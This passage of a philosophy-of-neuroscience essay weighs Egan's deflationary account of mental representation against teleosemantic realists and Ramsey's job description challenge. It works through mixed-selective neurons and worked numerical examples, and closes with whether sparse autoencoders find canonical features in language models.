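Egan also objects that content explains nothing in Shea's account. Shea argues that representations capture patterns that a list of nerve signals and muscle movements would miss. For example, an animal may catch the same object from many starting positions, using different movements each time. Egan agrees that this pattern exists, but says we can describe it by naming the internal states and what they correlate with outside the animal. She thinks it is convenient to add that the states represent those things, but that doing so explains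 nothing more.

Shea replies that correlations do not establish which outcomes are successes. In his book, he imagines two monkeys that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. One reliably grasps the grapes it sees, and the other reliably grasps 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea holds that neither is getting anything right or wrong when first created. Once grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and feedback has reinforced the habit, its later misses are failures. In a separate reply, Shea hypothesizes that in many central cases an outcome counts as a success because it is a task function.

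Egan could add this history to the theory proper, since learning and survival are causal facts too. The theory would then explain, without mentioning content, why we count some outcomes as successes. Shea could answer that if a state's correlation with food helps to explain a stabilised success, the state represents food, because that is all his theory means by representation. Content would then explain whatever those facts explain, just as heat explains whatever the motion of molecules explains. Egan and Shea may agree on every causal fact about the monkey and still disagree about whether some of those facts amount to representation.

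### Face cells that compute the same kind of function

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* tries to meet Egan's own standards for including content in a theory. On the paper's reading, she requires content to be essential to a state and naturalistic, meaning that it depends on a natural relation and not on what researchers find convenient to say. Egan denies that content is essential to a state.

The case study is a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao on cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used a statistical method to find the 25 dimensions along which the shapes varied most. These dimensions combined several features, such as the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as skin texture and colour. They could then describe each face with 50 numbers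 and generate new faces by choosing the numbers at random.

From each cell's responses, Chang and Tsao calculated an axis, a list of 50 numbers showing how strongly the cell responds to each dimension. The cell's output depends on the dot product of the face and the axis. To calculate this, we multiply each number for the face by the matching number for the axis and then add the results. A smaller example has two numbers for shape followed by two for appearance:

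| Cell | Axis | Face (2, 1, 3, 0) | Face (2, 1, 5, 0) | Face (4, 0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape cell | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Appearance cell | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 | 3 |

These cells are linear mixed-selective units because each output is a weighted sum. The shape cell gives 4 for all three faces, although the third has a different shape from the others. Chang and Tsao found that a real cell encoded about six dimensions on average. They reconstructed, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys had seen, and reported that about 200 cells were enough to decode any human face.

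Shape cells were most common in one set of face areas and appearance cells in another, but both kinds occurred in both places, so location does not distinguish them. The paper argues that their mathematical function does not either, since both kinds compute a dot product. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they encode, so the paper concludes that content is essential to the states. It also holds that nature limits the content, because a cell can represent only features that earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode.

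A deflationist has a good reply to the claim that the two cells compute the same function. The second face differs from the first only in appearance, and only the appearance cell's output changes, so the cells compute different functions, just as a machine that doubles numbers computes a different function from one that triples them. "Dot product" names a general operation, and a full description of each cell's function must also specify the axis.

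*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* anticipates this reply, arguing that unless we knew what the numbers in an axis stand for, we would not understand how the cells help to recognise faces. That seems right, but Egan could put the cells' correlations with hairlines and skin texture in the ecological component of her theory proper. The paper describes that component more loosely, as links to things like faces in general, but Egan's definition seems to allow precise correlations too.

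In another of the paper's thought experiments, faces become flat and start to make distinctive sounds, so that the content of the shape cells changes from shape to sound. The animal either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a different way, so in both cases the change of content goes with a change to the system. But for this to happen, cells that used to respond to shape have to start responding to sound, and a deflationist can use that causal change to explain the new behaviour. Refuting Egan would require a change of content that matters even when the causal facts stay the same.

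The decoding requirement also remains partly a hypothesis. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could recover the faces from the cells, and they think it likely that the brain does something similar. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* says that this needs further tests. Even if such tests succeed, they may not help every realist. The paper suggests that a toad may be able to decode only little black dots, although it feeds on flies. That is close to the content Neander assigns to the toad's representation and conflicts with the content Shea assigns.

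### What the disagreement changes in practice

Realists and deflationists predict the same output from a unit's inputs and wiring, and they can also agree on experimental results. Shea proposes testing for content by finding which correlation, if made stronger, would most improve performance. Suppose that only 80 out of 100 red, left-moving insects are edible. A unit that detected redness and leftward motion perfectly would still trigger 20 useless strikes, while one that detected edibility perfectly would trigger none. On Shea's account, this is evidence that the unit represents food. A deflationist can accept the result as a fact about what helps the animal without treating it as evidence of what the unit represents.

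Teleosemantic realists and deflationists can recommend different research when two laboratories describe a unit differently. Suppose engineers trained a network to find highways in satellite photographs, and someone now uses it to find rivers without further training. One unit is active for both. A laboratory that wants to know why the system keeps marking roads calls the unit a highway detector, while another that wants to know how the system finds rivers calls the unit a river detector.

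An etiological realist would conclude that the unit represents highways, because training rewarded its response to them. A defender of deployment functions would say it represents rivers, because of the job it does now. Each would think that at least one laboratory has the content wrong. If both laboratories had the causal facts right, a deflationist would see no reason for either to change its label.

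## Whether mixed-selective units count as representations

Egan and the teleosemanticists disagree mostly about what fixes a unit's content. William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* raises the more basic question of what a state has to do to be a representation. As Ward (2026) explains, Ramsey thinks that representation is a matter of function and separates what makes a state work as a representation from what it represents. To meet his job description challenge, a theory must explain what a representation does that an ordinary cause does not.

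*Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that teleosemantics, a theory of content, leaves this challenge unanswered because it assumes that a state represents something and then works out what it represents. This criticism seems too quick when applied to Shea, who gives conditions under which a component represents, and on whose account a randomly wired unit that nothing uses has no content. But Ramsey could still ask why meeting those conditions makes a state more than a cause with a useful history.

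### Receptors and relays

Ramsey mainly objects to saying that a cell represents whatever reliably makes it fire. He calls states that respond this way receptors and argues that they only relay causal effects.

Philosophers have argued over a similar case, the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning arms rise and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. Egan reports that William Bechtel and Anthony Chemero think the angle of the arms represents the speed, while Ramsey thinks it does not. The arms and the valve explain the slowing, and it is hard to see what we add by saying the angle is about the speed. Ramsey also thinks the units in connectionist networks do not represent, and warns that if they count as representations, almost anything might.

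Ramsey is more willing to count structures that work like maps as representations. He describes a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a groove inside the car, shaped like the tunnel, steers its wheels. He holds that the groove represents the tunnel. Egan points out that the car cannot follow any other track. She also cites François Tonneau, who objected in *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), a review of Ramsey's book, that by this measure a key represents a lock.

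Mixed selectivity makes the challenge harder for many single units. We often say that a representation stands in for something, meaning roughly that a system can use it in place of the thing itself. A cell that responds only to red could stand in for redness. In the earlier example, r = 5X + 5Y, where X is 1 for red objects and Y is 1 for objects moving left. This unit is a poor stand-in for either property. Its output of 5 has the same effects whichever property is present, so a later process that depends on colour cannot rely on it.

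The problem may be widespread. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by scientists and philosophers, notes that activity all over the brain, even in early sensory areas, correlates with the animal's actions, choices and engagement. If correlation were enough for representation, a cell in the visual cortex might represent all of these as well as what the animal sees.

Conjunctive units do not have this weakness. A unit that responds only to red things moving left can stand in for that combination as well as a pure cell can stand in for red. Ramsey's objection to relays still applies to both, because it does not depend on how many things a unit responds to. Mixed selectivity therefore weakens one defence of receptors, but Ramsey would object to receptors even if every unit were pure.

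His preference for maps may even help the case for mixed units when we consider them together. In the two-neuron population from Hacohen and Vishne, one cell fires at (X + Y)/2 and the other at (X − Y)/2. Suppose one stimulus has X = 6 and Y = 2, and another has X = 8 and Y = 0. Plotted as points, they are √8, or about 2.83, apart. The population's responses are (4, 2) and (4, 4), which are 2 apart. All distances shrink by the same factor, √2, so the responses have the same layout as the stimuli.

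If a brain used these distances to judge how similar two stimuli are, it would be using the population much as a walker uses a map. Each neuron would be part of the map, though neither would preserve the layout alone. This goes beyond what Ramsey says about mixed selectivity, and Egan's point that neural states structurally resemble too many things would still apply. Even so, a population may count as a representation when a mixed unit within it does not.

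### What responses leave open

A unit that responds to two things does not necessarily represent both. The earlier example of phosphenes, the flashes people see when they press on an eye, comes from Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?* (2023). They add that alcohol affects the vestibular system, the organs of balance in the inner ear, yet nobody thinks this system represents how much someone has drunk. They argue that no amount of neuronal data alone can settle what a neuron represents.

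Their argument is clearest for a neuron in the visual cortex that fires only for long, rope-like shapes. One scientist thinks its job is to help the animal avoid danger, so it represents snakes and makes a mistake when it fires for a garden hose. Another thinks its job is to describe the scene accurately, so it represents long objects and is correct when it fires for the hose. Recording its responses to more objects will not show who is right, because each scientist can count responses that don't fit their view as errors.

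Behaviour does not settle what a mixed-selective unit represents either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves towards whichever side is active. Its behaviour is equally consistent with the receptors representing "light", "touch" or "light or touch". If we then learn that its ancestors' food tended to be near well-lit places, and find no similar benefit from moving towards a touch, we may call them light receptors and treat their response to touch as a side effect.

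These receptors are mixed-selective but may represent only light, so the example helps a realist who worries that mixed responses always mean mixed contents. But it depends on a convenient fact about ancestral food, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein admit that there is no clear-cut way to find a system's function. An equally simple fact is hard to imagine for a prefrontal cell that responds to one object, in one position in a sequence, before one kind of test.

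A preprint by Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, also asks for more than correlation. Many animals flee from a dark shape that quickly grows larger. The cells that trigger the escape correlate best with that pattern of light, but a pattern of light is not dangerous, and researchers widely assume that the animal represents something that is. The preprint sets four criteria for saying that neural activity represents a feature:

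- The activity correlates with the feature.
- It has some causal effect on behaviour.
- It has this causal role exclusively, so that without it the animal cannot produce the behaviour.
- It has a purpose that determines which cases are misrepresentations.

Single mixed-selective units are likely to have difficulty meeting the exclusivity criterion. If many cells each carry part of the information about a cue, an animal may still respond to the cue after losing one of them. The population could meet the criterion even if no single cell does.

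The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), reduces the list to three aspects. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, illustrates them with a mouse. Some of its neurons fire when it sees a predator (correlation), their firing makes it run (causal role), and they exist so that the mouse will survive (purpose). Each aspect builds on the one before, and neuroscientists may mean any of them when they say activity represents something.

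The invented unit r = 5X + 5Y correlates with redness, and it also helps cause behavior if its reader makes the animal strike. Whether it has a purpose depends on why the animal has the unit. A deflationist can accept all of these facts, including the unit's history, and still ask why having a purpose turns a cause into a representation.

### Ramsey's five conditions and Egan's answers

Ramsey sets at least five conditions on a theory of mental representation, and Egan addresses each of them in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*.

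1. *Mental representations should work sufficiently like familiar ones, such as sentences and maps.* Egan doubts that all the familiar ones share a single function. People often say that they stand in for things, and she thinks a vehicle does this too, in the same vague sense, once a gloss has given it a content.
2. *The content of a state should be causally relevant to what the state does.* Egan rejects this condition. She thinks it "puts the cart before the horse", because we choose a content to pick out some of a state's causes and effects, and the content does not explain them.
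3. *The theory should not count too many things as representations.* Egan replies that her account has no implications for governors or Venus flytraps, since it gives no general theory of what a representation is.
4. *The theory should not explain representation by assuming abilities such as understanding.* Egan thinks she meets this condition, because the processes she describes respond only to the causal properties of vehicles and never to their contents.
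5. *The theory should not explain representation away.* Egan rejects this condition too. A successful explanation of representation must at some point stop mentioning representation, and what remains may well look like a set of relays.

Egan argues well against requiring content to be causally relevant. Her adder example shows that a state can do its work whether or not anyone assigns it a number. Ramsey could instead require only that content help explain what the state does, without causing it. But Egan also denies that content does this, so the weaker requirement can't settle the matter without an independent argument that content explains something.

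Her defence against the charge of explaining representation away is weaker. She compares her account with biochemistry, which explains how living things work without any special life force. Some people may feel that this explanation leaves out life, but she thinks that is no reason to reject it.

Biochemists, however, reject the life force and still distinguish living from lifeless things by what they do. A bacterium feeds, grows and divides, and a grain of salt does none of these. Egan distinguishes representations from relays by whether the interpretation function assigns them contents, and it is the theorist who makes that assignment, not the state itself.

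Egan holds that a gloss is justified only if the internal state tracks something and the system uses that state. A signal travelling along the optic nerve could meet both requirements, but Ramsey would call it a relay rather than a representation.

So Egan declines Ramsey's challenge. She may be right to, because she suspects that "representation" covers a mixed collection of things with no interesting feature in common. If so, Ramsey is asking for a job description that does not exist. But since she declines the challenge, we cannot use her account to show that mixed-selective units do the job of a representation.

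*Representation Re-construed* tries to answer the challenge while still counting receptors as representations. It proposes that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms, which excludes governors. A mixed-selective cell in a monkey would then qualify more easily than a polysemantic unit in an image network, even if both responded to their inputs in the same way. The proposal fits how people usually talk about governors, but it does not identify any difference in what the two units do.

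### Before and after a label

Suppose an image network contains a polysemantic unit that nobody has labelled. On Monday, an engineer knows the unit's weights and knows that the network performs worse when it is removed. On Tuesday, she sees that the photographs that activate the unit most show mountains and highways, so she labels it "mountain or highway" in her notes.

According to Egan, the states in a theory function as representations if and only if an interpretation assigns them contents. Without one, they would be mere causal relays. Taken literally, this means that a mixed-selective unit changes from a relay to a representation when someone interprets it, even though its weights, inputs and effects on later layers stay the same.

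A thing can gain a new status without changing, as a stone does when two farmers agree to treat it as a boundary marker. But that agreement changes how the farmers act, because they then plough on different sides of the stone. The engineer's note does not change how the network treats the unit.

Egan needs assigning a content to be something that theorists do, and do for good reasons. If the mere existence of a mapping were enough, everything would be a representation, because a mapping is only a pairing of one set of items with another, and nobody has to write it down. There are pairings between the unit's states and share prices, and between the angles of a governor's arms and the days of the week. So we can't avoid the puzzle by saying that the interpretation already existed on Monday.

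Mathematical content complicates the test. On Monday the engineer could already describe the unit as computing a weighted sum, so on Egan's 2013 view its states represented numbers, and the label would add only content about photographs. But by that standard every unit that anyone described as computing a function would count as a representation, so the standard would not help us distinguish representations from relays.

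Egan would probably say that the test misunderstands her criterion. Her criterion is about when a theory of some capacity posits representations, and she warns that her answer "won't tell us what it is to function as a representation in general". On this reading, the engineer's theory changed on Tuesday, but the facts she discovered about which photographs activate the unit were already true on Monday.

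That way, a note in a file no longer seems to change a network. But it also means that we cannot say whether the unit is a representation without specifying whose theory we mean. If a colleague has the same data and prefers to work only with the weights, the unit is a representation in the engineer's theory but not in the colleague's, and neither of them has made a mistake. An etiological realist would say that training had made the unit a representation long before the engineer discovered this on Tuesday. Ramsey would ask what, if anything, the unit does that makes the engineer's description better than her colleague's.

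### How researchers use the word

Egan wants to describe what scientists do when they explain a capacity, so it matters how they use the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed this usage in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. They analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of 736 people who completed the survey.

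Each participant read about four imaginary experiments in which researchers recorded the brain's response to pictures. They then rated six descriptions of the response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three implied that the activity was about something, saying that it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus. Two were causal, "responds to" and "processes", and the sixth was "carries information about".

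| What the study examined | Result for "represents" among neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| Activity in a single neuron or in a whole brain area | no detectable difference |
| An area that responds only to faces, or to faces and houses | psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces (d = 0.3); no significant difference for neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
| An area that merely correlates with faces, or also belongs to a wider network | no detectable difference |
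| An area for faces that responds once to a house | both groups tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

A large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. But in the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to, processed or carried information about the stimulus.

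The comparison between faces alone and faces with houses comes closest to mixed selectivity. Favela and Machery conclude that psychologists require a response to be specific to count as a representation, which would exclude activity that occurs for different kinds of stimuli. Their result supports a weaker claim, because the difference in average agreement was modest and even a perfectly specific response left psychologists undecided. We also cannot infer what the participants would have said about a single mixed cell, since a brain area that responds to both faces and houses might have separate cells for each.

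The brain area that responds once to a house is like Fodor's example of a state that is normally caused by dogs but is caused one evening by a fox. Philosophers usually call this misrepresentation, but the scientists were unwilling to. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which cannot be wrong. This is awkward for realists who claim their theories capture what neuroscientists mean by "representation". It is also awkward for Egan, because she thinks one use of a gloss is to sort a mechanism's successes from its mistakes.

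The preference for causal descriptions fits her view better, as we would expect if the explanation is causal and talk of representation is an informal addition. But the participants may have been unsure simply because the descriptions were short. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) argues that its design does not suit its aim and that its conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

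Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, would let researchers keep the word "representation". In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), she says that what neuroscientists call representations often have little to do with mental representations. She sees harm only in confusing the two and claiming an explanation of the mind that nobody has. In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply to Ramsey that scientists should not abandon lines of research because philosophers want to exclude mere detectors from the concept. Nobody yet knows which neural properties will explain cognition, and they think more experiments will help make the concept precise.

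This is good research advice, and it suits mixed-selective cells, whose role is often unclear. It does not answer Ramsey, because a cell could be essential to an explanation of memory and still be a relay.

### Why posit representations at all?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that some cognition involves no content. What they call the hard problem of content is that correlation with something outside, even together with a biological function of responding to it, does not seem enough to produce content. Egan reports that they see three options, which are to give up content, hope to find some other natural basis for it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. They choose the first. Egan adds a fourth, to keep content but put it in the gloss.

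*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* replies that this option removes the main reason for positing mental representations. If talk of them is only a convenient label and their contents explain nothing, we no longer need content-carrying states to explain behaviour. If the deflationist's arguments succeed, they would support the view that some forms of cognition are contentless.

Egan can answer that representational vehicles, which she considers as real as genes, still explain behavior. If neuroscientists find that a certain pattern of neural activity makes a monkey look left, they have discovered something real, whatever they say the pattern represents.

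But Hutto and Myin could accept the pattern and everything it causes, and object only to calling it a representation. If the pattern would have the same effects without content, those effects give us no reason to call it one. Egan has to justify calling it a representation by the usefulness of the gloss.

*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) describes one use of saying that a cell represents something. A long chain of causes leads from the edge of a table, through the light and the retina, to a cell in the visual cortex. Saying that the cell represents an edge gives neuroscientists a convenient way to justify studying its connection with the table and ignoring the steps in between.

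The gloss "mountain or highway" is less helpful in this way. It still directs us to things in the world rather than to the network's earlier layers, but it does not give us one thing to study. If a unit has a thousand weights and no useful gloss, we lose even this reason to say that it represents something in the world. Mathematical content aside, Egan would then have to describe the unit as Hutto and Myin would, as a state that helps the network do its task but is not about anything in the world.

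## Whether vehicles can be identified without assigning content

When a unit has no useful gloss, Egan can be a realist only about the vehicle. Researchers still have to identify that vehicle among the signals in a brain or the units in a network. If they could do this only by first deciding what the signals are about, content would be part of the theory after all.

### Finding vehicles by looking for content

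Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists provisionally assign content while they are still identifying the vehicle. An experimenter starts with a variable, such as the onset of a cue, and looks for neural signals that correlate with it. She provisionally takes one of these signals to represent the variable and proposes a computation that uses it. Later results may lead her to revise the variable, the computation and even the signal. For example, she may stop counting a cell's spikes and measure their timing, or move from one cell to a whole population. Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might describe the tissue in purely causal language. But they think it would be a "verbal maneuver" to count only the finished description as theory and leave out the ascriptions of content that led to it.

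Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that experimental variables are not contents. An edge in front of the animal is one of the objective facts that help determine content, and its causal relation to the vehicle is an essential part of the theory proper. She and the realist disagree about whether such facts determine content completely. Egan treats the provisional label that guides a search as only a placeholder, which researchers can revise once they know which structures take part and exactly what activates them. The label may have helped them find the vehicle, but that does not make it essential to the vehicle.

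Egan seems right about this. Suppose a mechanic wants to know which of a car's unlabelled wires feeds the fuel gauge. She fills and drains the tank and looks for a wire whose voltage follows the fuel level. She has to vary the fuel, but she doesn't have to assume that the voltage is about fuel. Even if she had found the right bundle by wrongly guessing that the wire carried the oil temperature, that guess would not belong in her wiring diagram.

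Deciding which variables a researcher should look for is harder. In the earlier two-neuron population, one cell fires at (X + Y)/2 and the other at (X − Y)/2. Suppose X is the brightness of a left lamp and Y the brightness of a right lamp. An experimenter who varies one lamp at a time finds that both cells are mixed, and that the sum of their rates follows X and the difference follows Y. A colleague varies the total brightness, X + Y, and the contrast, X − Y. He finds that the first cell follows only the total and the second only the contrast, so both cells are pure. The first experimenter will report two directions in the population as the vehicles, while the colleague will report two single cells.

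Egan can say that all these correlations hold at once and that the next stage of the brain shows which matter. If a later cell adds the two rates, the left lamp drives it, whatever the experimenters chose to vary. But if later cells use all four quantities, or if nobody knows what they use, the choice of variables determines which vehicles appear in the theory.

This is a problem for Egan, who puts content in the gloss because natural facts are compatible with several candidate contents, and we choose among them according to our interests. If natural facts are also compatible with several candidate vehicles, the same reasoning would put vehicles in the gloss. Mace and Roskies suspect that her position is unstable and will turn into either full realism or pragmatism about both vehicles and content. They cite Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta as examples of the second view. Egan replies that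 she has independent reasons for each half of her position, but those reasons help only if vehicles are more determinate than contents.

### How indeterminate are vehicles in the brain?

Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, argues that they are highly indeterminate. Her example is the engram, the change that learning leaves in the brain and that later makes recall possible. Researchers have proposed molecules, synapses and groups of neurons as the vehicle. Mace separates two problems:

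- *Vehicle indefinity* means that a candidate has no clear boundary. If researchers add a few neurons to a group, they may have described the same vehicle better or picked out a different one. In practice, the precision of their instruments often sets the boundary.
- *Vehicle disjunctivism* means that several candidates remain and nobody can tell which is the real one. An experiment that alters a group of neurons usually alters their synapses and molecules too.

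The two problems make each other worse. Mace, following Cao, holds that researchers show that something reliably serves as a vehicle by finding it again at other times, in other brains and in other laboratories. To find it again, they need to know what to look for. A loose description, such as "the group in which a certain percentage of cells in this region is active", makes this easier, but it ignores which cells are active and what happens at their synapses, so it cannot rule out the rival candidates.

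Mace concludes that there is good reason to be a pragmatist about vehicles. But she describes both problems as gaps in our knowledge, which makes her argument weaker than Egan's about the frog. Egan holds that knowing all the natural facts would not settle what the frog's state represents. Mace does not show that someone who knew everything about an engram would be unable to say which structure stores the memory. She thinks the usual ways of closing such gaps fail here, but they may fail only because present tools are crude.

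In the discussion under her essay, Mace lists the tests researchers commonly use. A proposed vehicle should correlate with the state it is supposed to be about, blocking it should reduce the relevant behaviour, recreating it should produce the behaviour, and the proposal should fit the other data. Only the first test involves what the vehicle is about. A reader then asked whether causal organisation provides the real explanation. Mace largely agreed, and accepted that her concerns could be restated as problems in identifying causal structure "without too much loss". If so, they are problems for everyone who studies the brain, including people who never mention content.

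Burnston describes a case in which looking for content seems to have led researchers to the wrong vehicle. Monkeys chose between two options that differed in value and cost. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in such choices, correlate with the value of the option the animal chooses, and in one model these cells formed a separate stage of the decision. Hunt and colleagues used principal component analysis, which uses no information about what the recordings mean and finds the few patterns that account for most of their variation. One pattern reflected how quickly activity rose across the whole population. Once the researchers took it into account, chosen value no longer helped explain the cells' responses. Activity rose faster when the options were valuable, so they concluded that the correlation with chosen value was a by-product of the population's activity and not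 a separate step in the decision.

This suggests that facts about causal organisation can correct a search guided by content. But such analyses rarely identify vehicles on their own. In the experiment with moving and coloured dots, Mante and colleagues had to use the task's variables to find an axis for each. Other methods use labels from the start. Linear discriminant analysis, for instance, finds the directions that best separate categories the researcher has already named.

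Burnston also doubts that the dots experiment supports a single division into vehicles. Shea counts one vehicle for the context and another that varies in two ways, with motion and with colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count separate vehicles for motion and colour, or treat all three variables as dimensions of a single vehicle. Shea thinks merging the context with the inputs would explain less, but Burnston regards this as a pragmatic reason. His own test, which separates vehicles by the distinct effects of each variable, also requires that these effects help the system perform its task. So we can't apply the test until we have a task and a list of variables.

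There can still be a definite answer about what the vehicles are once we have chosen what to measure against, as with a train passenger's velocity. Egan already groups physical states by their role in the capacity under study, but the theorist chooses that capacity. Burnston is drawn to Chirimuuta's "perspectival" realism about computational models, roughly the view that they describe something real but always from a particular scientific standpoint. According to Mace, Chirimuuta sees talk of representation as a way to simplify the brain and relate its activity to distant things. For a pragmatist of this kind, a vehicle is partly a product of that simplification.

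### Neurons, directions and learned features

Many of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit, read every weight and change one number while holding the rest fixed. If several sets of vehicles still seem equally good, the ambiguity is not due to crude instruments.

The obvious candidates for vehicles are single units, or neurons, but many of these are polysemantic. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. They often use "feature" for both such a direction and the property it is supposed to represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the vehicle sense from the content sense. From here on, "feature" means the direction.

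A popular way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity x as a combination of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction and each z is its level, which cannot be negative. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of units. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction while keeping most levels at zero, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero. The autoencoder is trained without labels for the directions. People add these afterwards by looking at the texts or images that activate each direction.

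This looks like a counterexample to Mace and Roskies, since the candidate vehicles are identified before their contents. It would be a very good one if the strong feature hypothesis were true. On this hypothesis, everything a network computes passes through such directions and each direction stands for one simple thing, so a large enough catalogue of them would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model is safe. They point out that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition into features.

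The weaker claim, that many directions follow recognisable properties of the input, has good support, but there are several reasons to doubt the strong one. First, it is unclear which concepts are simple. "Dog" covers many breeds, and a larger catalogue of features can always split it further, in the extreme case until there is one feature for every training example. Second, some internal variables have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. A counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step affects the result but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Third, a network may be able to do something without any direction that stands for the relevant knowledge. A chess program that picks a move by searching possible continuations need not contain a state that records why the move is good.

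Egan can easily accept the first two points, since she treats labels as glosses and allows vehicles that have none. The third is harder for her to accept because she is a realist about vehicles and, if it is right, some abilities might have no separate vehicle.

### Three features in two units

Even if every feature is a direction, the activity may not determine which features are present. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

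f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The layer is in the state (−1, 0), which equals f₂ + f₃. But the three directions add up to zero, so we can add the same amount of each without changing the state. For any t above 0,

(−1, 0) = t·f₁ + (1 + t)·f₂ + (1 + t)·f₃

| t | Level of f₁ | Level of f₂ | Level of f₃ | Active features | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
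| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Every row describes the state exactly. A sparse autoencoder with these three directions would choose the first, because it prefers few active features.

Even this preference gives the first row only when combined with two other choices, which are to rule out negative levels and to limit the autoencoder to three directions. If levels could be negative, −1 times f₁ would describe the state with a single active feature. A fourth direction, f₄ = (−1, 0), would also do so. If f₂ is active for blue things and f₃ for squares, f₄ would be a feature for blue squares.

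Whether the preference for few features belongs to the network or to the analyst depends on what the next layer does with the only two numbers it receives, −1 and 0. Suppose it has three readers, one for each original direction. Each reader multiplies the state's two numbers by the matching numbers in its direction, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the state (−1, 0), the f₁ reader outputs 0 and the other two output 0.5. The first row fits these outputs best because it is the only one in which f₁ is absent. In such a network, there is a causal reason to say that f₂ and f₃ are active and f₁ is not.

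A different next layer might have only one reader, along (−1, 0), which would favour the single feature f₄. If the network only computed weighted sums, with no cut-off anywhere, its later stages would give us no reason to prefer any row. We could still prefer the shortest description, but that would be our preference rather than a fact about the network.

A theorem suggests that such freedom may be rare in large networks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each of a model's states combines at most K features from a fixed stock, that every combination of K features occurs in enough different proportions, and that the directions are far enough from cancelling out for the levels to be recoverable from the state. They prove that no other set of directions can then describe every state exactly with fewer than K features at a time, or with the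 same K and the same number of directions. A set with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2K features at once.

The three-feature layer meets these conditions only if one feature is active at a time. If two can be active together, the theorem requires that no combination of up to four features cancel out, but the three features here do. Real models have thousands of units, which makes the condition easier to satisfy, but the theorem does not show that any real model builds its states this way. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption behind it.

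### How far features depend on the method

If autoencoders revealed the network's own vehicles, a larger one should keep a smaller one's features and add new ones, and two of the same size should find the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the first expectation on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken into smaller parts.

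They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others overlapped with features it already had, and improved the reconstruction only when they replaced those features. Some of the overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller autoencoder, as the blue-square feature would resemble f₂ and f₃. They illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. An autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two per object, or it could learn nine, one for each combination, and use one per object. Training favours the nine combinations because it favours having few features active at a time.

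Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that one of their GPT-2 autoencoders had learned. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones, on average. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. The simpler directions accounted for 55.47% of the variance, so many features are partly combinations of them, but the simpler directions do not fully reproduce the features. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose an autoencoder size that suits the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

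Paulo and Belrose tested the second expectation. They trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the features also matched in the weights that detect them. In the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Across nine autoencoders for a smaller model, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

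Many of the features that had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should see an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Cao and Chirimuuta, as Mace and Roskies describe them, hold a similar view of vehicles in the brain.

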